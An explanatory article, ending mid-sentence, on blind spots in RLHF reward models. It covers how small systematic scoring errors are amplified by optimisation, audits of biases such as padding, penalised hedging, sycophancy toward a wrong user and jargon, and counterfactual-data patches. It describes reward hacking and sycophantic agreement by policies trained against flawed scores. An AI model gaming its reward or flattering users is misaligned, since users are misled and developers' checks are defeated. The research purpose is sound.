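# Targeted Patches for Blind Spots in Learned Reward Models

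## How a reward model is trained and where blind spots come from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers need one because no formula measures the qualities they want from a language model, such as helpfulness, honesty about gaps in its knowledge, and a readable style. So they have people or other language models judge which of two answers is better, train a reward model to reproduce those judgments, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy. The score stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers actually want from the policy but nobody can measure at the scale that training needs.

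Reward models make both random and systematic errors. Random errors make some scores slightly too high and others slightly too low. A blind spot is a class of answers that a reward model misjudges in the same direction, for instance by rewarding length or penalising honest doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found such systematic errors persisting in five current reward models. A patch is a correction that targets one identified blind spot and aims to leave the model's other judgements unchanged.

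### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that the rater preferred. The usual way of turning pairs into scores, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and answer A beats answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, with r the score, gives

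P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score gap of 0 between two answers means even odds that either is preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a predicted chance of about 73% of being preferred, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap.

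To build the model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. They then adjust the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome, so pairs that it already ranks confidently and correctly barely change the model.

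The loss accounts for disagreement among raters. If 73 raters in 100 pick answer A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about one point higher than B. The loss doesn't depend on why they picked A, so this gap is the same whether they noticed a factual error in B or liked A's bullet points.

### From a score to a policy

The simpler way to use the score is best-of-N. For each prompt, the policy samples N answers, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, and a larger N means stronger optimisation for the score.

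Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Over many rounds the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Without a brake this process can drift into odd text that happens to score highly, so developers charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The charge uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference probability. It is zero when the two agree. In the standard form, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write it, training looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts x and answers y,

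r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β is the price of each unit of drift. The problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π, the objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π_opt. This is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π is π_opt. So the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and then rescaled. Real training algorithms only approximate this policy, but the formula shows how strongly the score affects an answer's probability. One extra point multiplies an answer's odds against an otherwise equal answer by 2.7 at β = 1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

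### Why a small systematic error grows

Suppose a policy flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and a reward model scores every flattering answer half a point too high. For simplicity, assume the answers are otherwise equal. This is a slight bias, equivalent under the Bradley-Terry formula to raters preferring the flattering answer 62 times in 100. The optimal policy flatters in about 15% of its answers at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.25, and 94% at β = 0.1. Best-of-16 sampling from the original policy returns a flattering answer whenever at least one of the sixteen draws flatters, which happens 81% of the time.

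Now suppose the reward model's errors are random instead of favouring flattery, so that it adds or subtracts half a point whatever the answer's tone. Flattering and plain answers then get the same boost on average, and the share of flattery stays at about 10% however low β goes. The random errors cancel across a class of answers but not within any single answer, so some of the optimisation is wasted on answers whose scores were raised by chance.

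*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general rule. Under the optimal policy, the frequency of any property changes by the covariance, across the reference policy's answers, between having the property and the weight exp(score/β), divided by Z. Training amplifies the property if this covariance is positive and suppresses it if negative. For a yes-or-no property, the change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the property's frequency before training, so mild optimisation has little effect on how often a policy flatters if it almost never did so before. A parallel theorem covers best-of-N. Under strong optimisation, the exponential weight favours the highest scores so heavily that a few very high-scoring flattering answers can make the covariance positive even where flattering answers score lower on average.

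Shapira and colleagues also tested the rule. For questions in which the user states a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then ran best-of-N with an ordinary policy. Under the same reward model, agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest, so the sign of the gap in average scores predicted whether agreement would rise or fall.

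The effect of optimisation on the true reward is harder to observe, because measuring it would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the small models, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score fitted the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b.

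Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gain in true reward would shrink in proportion to the noise. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, each extra point of score would add only half a point of true reward, but the true reward would still rise whenever the score did. It fell instead, so either the errors were of another kind or the noise had a less convenient distribution than the calculation assumes. A blind spot would be an error of another kind. Its effect is small while few answers fall into it, but becomes large once optimisation fills the policy's output with such answers.

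Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not raise the true reward. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident-sounding answers that help no more than plain ones, and repeating rare tokens that score well through an accident of training. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward has learned the wrong task, though it may perform that task well on new prompts.

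### Where blind spots come from

Some blind spots begin with the raters. Shapira and colleagues analyse how raters' preferences affect the reward for agreeing with a user's false belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can change the average reward gap between those two groups, so they calculate the log-odds that raters favour agreement in each such pair and average them. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the sign of that average determines which group scores higher. Correcting answers can score higher even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters favour agreement 60–40 in nine pairs out of ten and reject it 98–2 in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

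Why raters lean towards agreement is less settled. An agreeing answer may feel kinder, or the rater may share the user's misconception. In the second case, the lean should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and it would be easy to check.

Other blind spots can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Suppose careful answers in a dataset tend to be longer. Raters reward the care, but the reward model learns to reward length, which is easier to detect. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning a property that affects the score but does not itself make an answer better. Lamparth and colleagues define the term more strictly, relative to the audit data, which is the fixed set of prompts and answers used to evaluate a reward model. Under their definition, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward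 on that data does not depend on it when the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. They concede that length is an awkward case. An extra paragraph may be padding, or it may contain the missing step of a proof, and a definition that treats length as one feature cannot distinguish the two.

A reward model starts as a language model, so it can also have biases from before its preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on different base models differed in their values even when they shared the same preference data and training procedure.

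### What comparisons cannot settle

Even a large number of preference pairs will not prevent blind spots if the pairs are of the wrong kind. Suppose the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one. A reward model that gives two points for accuracy, one that gives two points for length, and one that gives one point for each will make identical predictions on every pair, and a million more such pairs would not distinguish them. They differ only on long wrong answers and short right ones, and the policy can generate any number of long wrong answers.

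Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work for the general point that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Telling them apart requires information from outside the dataset, such as a counterfactual pair, in which two answers to the same prompt differ, as far as possible, in only one property. Someone must still decide whether that property should affect the reward. If raters prefer longer answers, the comparisons will accurately reflect that preference, but the designers may not want a policy that pads its answers.

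A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs depends only on which answer scores higher, but the optimal policy depends on how much higher. Doubling every score, for example, has the same effect on that policy as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

### Kinds of reward model

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which gives the whole answer one score. Lambert writes that most preference training uses the Bradley-Terry version. For tasks with checkable answers, outcome reward models learn from labels that mark the final result as "correct" or "incorrect", so an answer with faulty reasoning counts as correct if its final result is right. Process reward models address this by scoring each step of the reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. They need labels for every step, and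 a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

A language model can also act as a judge without special training. It receives instructions, a prompt and usually two answers, and writes a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt with instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which is in effect a list of suspected blind spots. He reports that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward model benchmarks. Rubric scoring narrows the judge's task. Somebody writes a checklist for the prompt, a language model marks each item, and the marks are added up to give a score. The criteria are then open to inspection, but an answer can still earn marks by appearing to meet them, and anything missing from the checklist earns no marks. Lamparth and colleagues frame their analysis of biased rewards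 to cover any method that produces a number, including rubrics and automatic checkers.

### Patches and general protections

Developers already use general protections against reward model errors, whereas a patch targets a specific one. An ensemble combines several reward models, which dampens the errors that its members do not share, but members trained on the same raters' judgements may well share those raters' bias. Fein and colleagues note that ensembles, like methods that cap or compress the score, act on the score as a whole and cannot single out one feature for removal. A stronger KL penalty limits the harm from every blind spot, but also the benefit from everything the reward model gets right. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping the training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. More data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting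 Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The law fitted their experiments closely. Where data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Their labels follow the true reward except for random noise, so the law describes raters with no systematic bias. A thousand times as many labels from biased raters would reproduce the bias more precisely. A patch targets that bias directly, but risks what Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution, in which optimisation shifts to another bias and the true reward does not improve.

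## How blind spots are found

Researchers have to find a blind spot before they can patch it. They usually do this by suspecting a bias and testing for it. They have also trained a language model to suggest biases to test for and used the reward model to score every possible one-word answer to see which score highest.

### Testing a named suspicion

An auditor who suspects that a reward model penalises expressions of uncertainty can take a correct answer, write a second version that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and score both with the model. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, so the difference in their scores is the effect of the hedge. One pair is weak evidence, but a difference that recurs over thousands of questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

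Fein and colleagues ran audits of this kind on five reward models. Three share a training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but start from different language models. The other two are a Llama-based model from the research institute AllenAI and, for contrast, an older model based on DeBERTa. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, from school mathematics (GSM8K) to exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), so it is clear which answer should score higher. The table gives the main results in per cent, except for the drop caused by a hedge, which is in percentage points.

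| Reward model | Right solution beats wrong one, concise | Right solution beats wrong one, padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Sides with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

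For the length test, a small Llama model attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times. Fein and colleagues kept one right and one wrong solution to each problem, then had the same model pad the right one without changing its answer. The concise right solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the padded ones 477. A reward model unaffected by padding would pick the right solution equally often whether or not it was padded. DeBERTa did no better than chance on concise solutions but reached 84% on padded ones, which suggests that it was mostly picking the longer text. The four newer models' accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 25 points when the right solution was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected and reversed the bias.

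The finding that these four models penalise verbosity comes from padded mathematics solutions and may not hold for other answers. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse answers to varied prompts, the same models gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between score and length ranging from 0.27 to 0.47. The two findings are compatible, since longer answers there may simply be better. The models that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) audited with other rewrites preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time.

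Every model penalized expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues argue that a competent reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. Putting a hedge in front of the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the plain version of a wrong answer usually scored above the hedged version. At least on GSM8K, the penalty also applied to questions where the models lacked good grounds for confidence. On questions that the reward models themselves got wrong, the four newer ones still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time.

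A related test appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label scored best. If the scores were well calibrated, the "high" label would score best mainly on questions the reward model gets right. The rank correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

To test whether reward models favor a user's answer, Fein and colleagues added a line to the prompt in which the user proposes one. They counted only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so that uncertainty about the answer could not explain agreement with a mistaken user. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the reward models scored it highest in 24% to 63% of cases. When the user proposed the right answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose it 99.6% of the time, which fits a general lean towards the user. DeBERTa chose it only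 60% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without a hint. Some of DeBERTa's 63% error rate with wrong hints must therefore come from the changed wording of the prompt rather than from deference.

The order of options in the prompt also affected performance. When the prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, DeBERTa did better if the right one came last, while the newer models generally did better if it came first. The effect varied widely by dataset. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap was 24 points on GSM8K and zero on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

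The last effect Fein and colleagues report concerns the style of particular language models. The evidence for it is weaker because it does not come from counterfactual pairs. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable an answer was under that model, per byte of text, relative to the median of the other nine. A high value marks an answer that the model was unusually likely to write. Across 4,800 answers, the typical correlation between this measure and the reward score was only about 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was positive under all five reward models and reached 0.37. Fein and colleagues interpret this as a reward for familiar style, though they acknowledge that the signal is entangled with content. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5's might also be better, and a correlation across ordinary text cannot separate the two explanations. Shared model family does not simply explain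 the effect either, since the scores of Skywork-Qwen-0.6B correlated slightly negatively with the style of the model it was built from.

The same approach also detects social biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added short demographic phrases to the front of answers and found racial and gender bias in reward models trained on various open datasets.

This kind of test can find only biases that somebody has already thought of. It can also miss a bias whose direction depends on the type of prompt. If a reward model adds a point for bullet points in technical answers and deducts a point for them in letters of condolence, the average effect over an even mix of these prompts is zero. An auditor would have to suspect the pattern already to know to split the data by prompt type. The test also relies on questions with known answers, a limitation that Fein and colleagues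 acknowledge. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, and a bias that appears only in advice or creative writing would not show up on GSM8K. Finally, no rewrite changes exactly one thing. A padded solution has more steps where a mistake can occur, so some of the lost points may be a fair penalty.

### Having a language model propose the suspicion

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, the explainer, to guess why one answer scores higher than another. The explainer receives a prompt and two answers with different reward scores, and writes short descriptions of what the higher-scoring answer does that the other does not, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". The paper calls each description a mechanism.

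A plausible description may have nothing to do with the score, so the method tests it by editing both answers. A language model first checks that the behaviour is present in the higher-scoring answer and weak or absent in the lower-scoring one, and marks the phrases that show it. A second call then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores the edited answers, and the description passes if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

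One of the paper's examples uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the explanation to the start of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Both scores moved in the expected direction, but the first edit changed more than the order. The weaker answer had claimed that cattle have wings, and the new opening made this muddled answer clearer, which may explain part of the rise.

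He and colleagues train the explainer in two stages. It first learns the format from 4,825 examples in which GPT-4o wrote the mechanisms. It then generates several candidates for each of 4,000 pairs of answers, and the editing test determines which ones pass. Direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, trains the explainer to favour the kind of candidate that passes. After that it can propose mechanisms for a new pair without any editing, although each proposal still needs a check.

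On 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms per pair, 38–48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both edits, depending on the explainer and the reward model. The pass rate was 35–38% for GPT-4o without special training and 19–23% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. The test is lenient because even a tiny change in the right direction counts. If each edit independently moved the score up or down at random, both would succeed a quarter of the time.

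To look for biases rather than explanations in general, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both edits and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered what was left, which produced six suspected biases:

- padding that adds words but little content
- formal, expert-sounding phrasing
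- repeating the user's own details back to them
- branching out into neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
- firmer wording than the content justifies
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence", that make an answer look well calibrated

The last item seems to conflict with the penalty for expressing doubt in Fein and colleagues' audit. A vague hedge may lower the score while a numerical one raises it, but this is a guess because the two studies used different reward models. It would be easy to test with counterfactual pairs.

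He and colleagues stress that their method needs no predefined list of biases, which is true of the final step but less so of the training. GPT-4o wrote the first examples from instructions that named some likely shortcuts, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence, and three of the six discoveries closely match those. About a fifth of the training pairs also came from datasets of known reward hacks. The explainer may be better at recognising familiar biases in a new reward model than at finding unfamiliar ones.

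They then used the discoveries to build a patch. For each bias, they took existing preference pairs, rewrote the rejected answer to include the suspect behaviour, and kept the pair if GPT-4o judged that the preferred answer was still better. This gave 528 to 811 new pairs for each of three reward models, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs for retraining. As a control, they retrained each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general judgement. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy before retraining, after retraining on ordinary data, and after retraining with targeted data.

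| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The targeted data gave better results than the control, ordinary data alone, on both bias benchmarks for all three models. On RewardHackBench, however, the control produced 60–70% of the improvement. The targeted pairs accounted for most of the improvement only on JudgeBiasBench, and only for the first two models. The Skywork model, which was the strongest to begin with, barely changed. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy category fell from 79.5% to 77.1%, though it fell slightly further with ordinary data. None of these tests involved training a policy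 against the patched model, so they do not show whether optimisation would have found another weakness.

The search's most important limitation is that it misses most blind spots that begin with the raters, because a bias must show up as a disagreement with the human label. If raters like flattery and the reward model has learned to like it from them, the two agree and the filter discards the pair. The search also largely misses properties that both answers in a pair share, because the explainer works from differences. A mechanism must fit in a short sentence and respond to a small edit, which suits padding but not a fault that depends on the structure of a whole argument or on several features occurring together.

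### Scoring every possible one-word answer

When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one instead of proposing candidates. A language model reads and writes text using a fixed list of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Gemma 2 about 256,000. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten public reward models score every token on their lists as the answer. They call this exhaustive token search. The search stops at one token because Llama 3 already allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

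The rankings differed sharply between reward models, even those from the same developer. Common tokens tended to score higher than they deserved. Words for some identity groups scored very low, and one Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" beside "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output may have caused these low scores. If raters reject hateful answers that mention a group, a reward model could learn to penalize the mention as well as the hatred.

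Finding errors in a complete ranking requires a standard to judge it by. Christian and colleagues (2026) took theirs from psychology, where researchers have compiled dictionaries of words for agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("freedom", "success"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). They compared how reward models based on Llama and on Gemma rank these words across 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only the dictionaries' nouns for this comparison, not the whole vocabulary.

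Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect something like values and not just a bias toward certain words. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and extended to the top-ranked tokens, which would affect a policy most. On average, the ten best-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

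Where does the difference come from? Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after those models had learned to follow instructions. They then compared the language models with a formula that comes from rearranging the one for the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

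For almost any two language models, one can calculate an implicit reward that would turn one into the other. Tokens that neither model would ever produce dominate the raw version of this reward. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first token's score to almost zero and the second's to about 0.35. On this measure, the token that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model was "Freedom". "Love" ranked second at the other end, behind a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

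They also trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same data and settings, and ran the full token search during training. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models shrank early, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In further runs with different amounts of data, the two came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and remained distant from the others even with the most data they tried.

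It is unclear whether such a lean is a blind spot, because nobody can say whether love or freedom is the correct answer. But the two reward models were trained on identical comparisons, so the raters' judgements cannot explain why they differ. Either at least one model departs from what the raters preferred, or the comparisons did not settle the question and the base model determined the answer. In both cases the developers get a value judgement they did not choose, and collecting modestly more preference data of the same kind may not remove it.

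The search covers every one-token answer, but only for 54 variations of one question, a tiny sample of what users ask. A one-token answer cannot contain padding, hedge a claim, flatter at length or list its points in a bad order, so this method misses nearly everything in Fein and colleagues' audit. Christian and colleagues report that a guided search for longer answers, up to nine tokens, found similar patterns. That search is not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring answer, and nine tokens is still far shorter than an ordinary reply.

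### When a search finds nothing

Finding no bias in a small search is weak evidence that there is none. If a bias affects 2% of pairs, a sample of 50 will contain no example of it 36% of the time. A bias that is rare in the sample can still do serious harm once training starts. If a property appears in one answer in a thousand and earns five undeserved points, a sample of 100 answers would probably contain no example of it, but at β = 0.5 the optimal policy would show it in 96% of its answers.

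A reward model can pass a large, well-designed test for a bias and still show that bias in use. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case in which the suspected bias was a preference for answers containing the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote one answer with the keyword and one without. A reward model known to have the bias scored the keyword answer higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four public reward models gave the keyword answers lower scores on average, so an auditor would have passed them. But when the same four models scored answers during best-of-N sampling, all four gave the answers with the keyword a higher average score. Three reward models trained with methods meant to resist reward hacking also favoured the keyword answers during sampling.

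One likely explanation is that the two methods measure different things. A counterfactual pair isolates the keyword's own effect on the score. But the theorem of Shapira and colleagues implies that whether optimisation amplifies a property depends on how it varies with the score across the policy's own answers. Suppose that mentioning AI lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points, but the policy's answers that mention AI are also better written, which raises their score by 0.5. Answers with the keyword then score 0.3 points higher overall, and selection will spread it. The reward model may be scoring the writing correctly and still produce a policy that talks about AI all the time. A test on fixed audit data cannot rule this out, because the link between the keyword and the good writing exists only in the policy's output.

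A search that finds no blind spots is more convincing if it can recover a bias that researchers planted. Christian and colleagues tested their comparison of language models this way. They trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words connected with authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and their weighted measure ranked all ten at the top. This is good evidence that the method would detect a strong shift in one-word answers. Testing it on faults in longer answers would require planting a different bias, and the result would still only cover faults similar to the planted one. Automated attacks, which search for bad answers with high scores, depend less on guessing what a fault looks like, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was weak.

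## Retraining on paired examples of a known pattern

Once an audit has found a blind spot, the most direct patch is to train the reward model on examples of it. Counterfactual data augmentation adds preference pairs in which the rejected answer shows the suspect pattern. The developer finds existing pairs in which neither answer shows the pattern, has a language model rewrite the rejected answer so that it does, and keeps the original preferred answer as the better one. The developer then fine-tunes the existing reward model on the new pairs, sometimes mixed with ordinary ones.

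### One pair, worked through

Suppose a reward model overrates jargon, and the prompt is "Why does bread go stale so fast in the fridge?" The preferred answer is that starch in the bread crystallises, which happens fastest just above freezing. The rejected answer is that cold air dries the bread out. The rewriter turns the rejected answer into "Refrigerated storage drives moisture desorption from the crumb matrix", which is the same mistake in jargon. In the new pair, the unchanged preferred answer is ranked above this version.

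Suppose the reward model gives the right answer 2 points, the plain wrong answer 1 point and the wrong answer in jargon 2.5 points. In the original pair, the right answer leads by one point, so the loss is 0.31. In the new pair, it trails by half a point, so the loss is 0.97 and the gradient is more than twice as large. Training can reduce this loss by lowering the score for jargon or raising the score for the right answer. Over hundreds of pairs on different subjects, lowering the score for jargon is easier because the wrong answers all share it.

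The new pairs don't specify how far the correction should go. Let w be the number of points that jargon adds, here 1.5, and hold everything else fixed. The right answer's lead in the new pair is then 1 − w. If jargon should make no difference, the correct value of w is 0, but the loss keeps falling beyond that point, from 0.31 at w = 0 to 0.05 at w = −2. Since the answer with jargon loses in every new pair, training on them teaches the model to penalize jargon rather than ignore it. Only the ordinary data, in which some good answers contain jargon, and the short length of the fine-tuning limit this penalty.

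The method also assumes that the preferred answer is still the better one after the rewrite. That assumption is fairly safe for jargon but less so for a rewrite that turns a muddled paragraph into a clear list, so He and colleagues had GPT-4o check each new pair before keeping it.

### Five biases, five patches

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied this recipe to four public reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset. It covered five properties: length, list formatting (which it calls "structure"), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

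The researchers first looked for imbalances in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters had preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon was slight, and raters were probably rewarding the expertise that accompanies jargon in ordinary data rather than the jargon itself. When people compared versions of the same answer with and without jargon, they chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time.

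GPT-4o built those comparisons by rewriting an answer to strengthen one property, then rewriting the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, so both sides show GPT-4o's writing habits. People judged 100 pairs for each property, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair. The paper reports skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with the property. Skew should match the rate at which people prefer that version. The paper also reports miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

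GPT-4o also wrote the training pairs, between 500 and 1,000 for each bias. Fine-tuning on them lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results varied widely between the five patches. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Property | Rewritten pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
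|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

All of the average improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. The other three properties together got slightly worse, although their intervals all include no change. The structure and sycophancy patches targeted biases that these models did not have, which a developer could have discovered by measuring human preferences first. Before fine-tuning, the models preferred lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often. Fine-tuning on one-sided pairs pushed both rates down, away from the human rates.

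The largest improvement, on vagueness, was measured against the weakest standard. The vagueness questions concerned research on language processing and needed expert judges, so three of the paper's authors supplied the human verdicts. The structure result may also be unreliable, because the instruction the paper prints for removing list formatting is identical to the one for removing flattery. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

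Average scores on the general benchmark RewardBench barely changed. The researchers also fine-tuned on length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, close to the results of the separate patches, so at least these three patches did not undo one another. The RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

It is less clear how well the patches work on text that GPT-4o didn't rewrite. GPT-4o produced both the training and test pairs, following the same instructions for adding each property, so the models learned to discount GPT-4o's version of jargon on questions they hadn't seen. Jargon from a human specialist, or from a policy trained to raise its score, may look different, and the researchers concede that their synthetic rewrites may miss natural variation. Like He and colleagues, they did not optimise a policy against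 the patched models. RewardBench, which they call a coarse measure, could easily miss a new bias.

### Ties for what should not matter

Crome, the method Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, doesn't need a list of biases because it starts with the qualities that should count. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to each question depends on, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them. The improved version should score higher than the original, and the original should score higher than the damaged version.

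These pairs alone leave an ambiguity, since making an answer clearer often makes it longer too. To separate the two, Srivastava and colleagues take both answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label the result a tie. An explanation of stale bread is useless to somebody who wants the capital of Peru, however clear it is. If one version still scores higher, the difference must come from properties that earn points whatever the question, such as length. For a score gap of Δ, each tied pair adds

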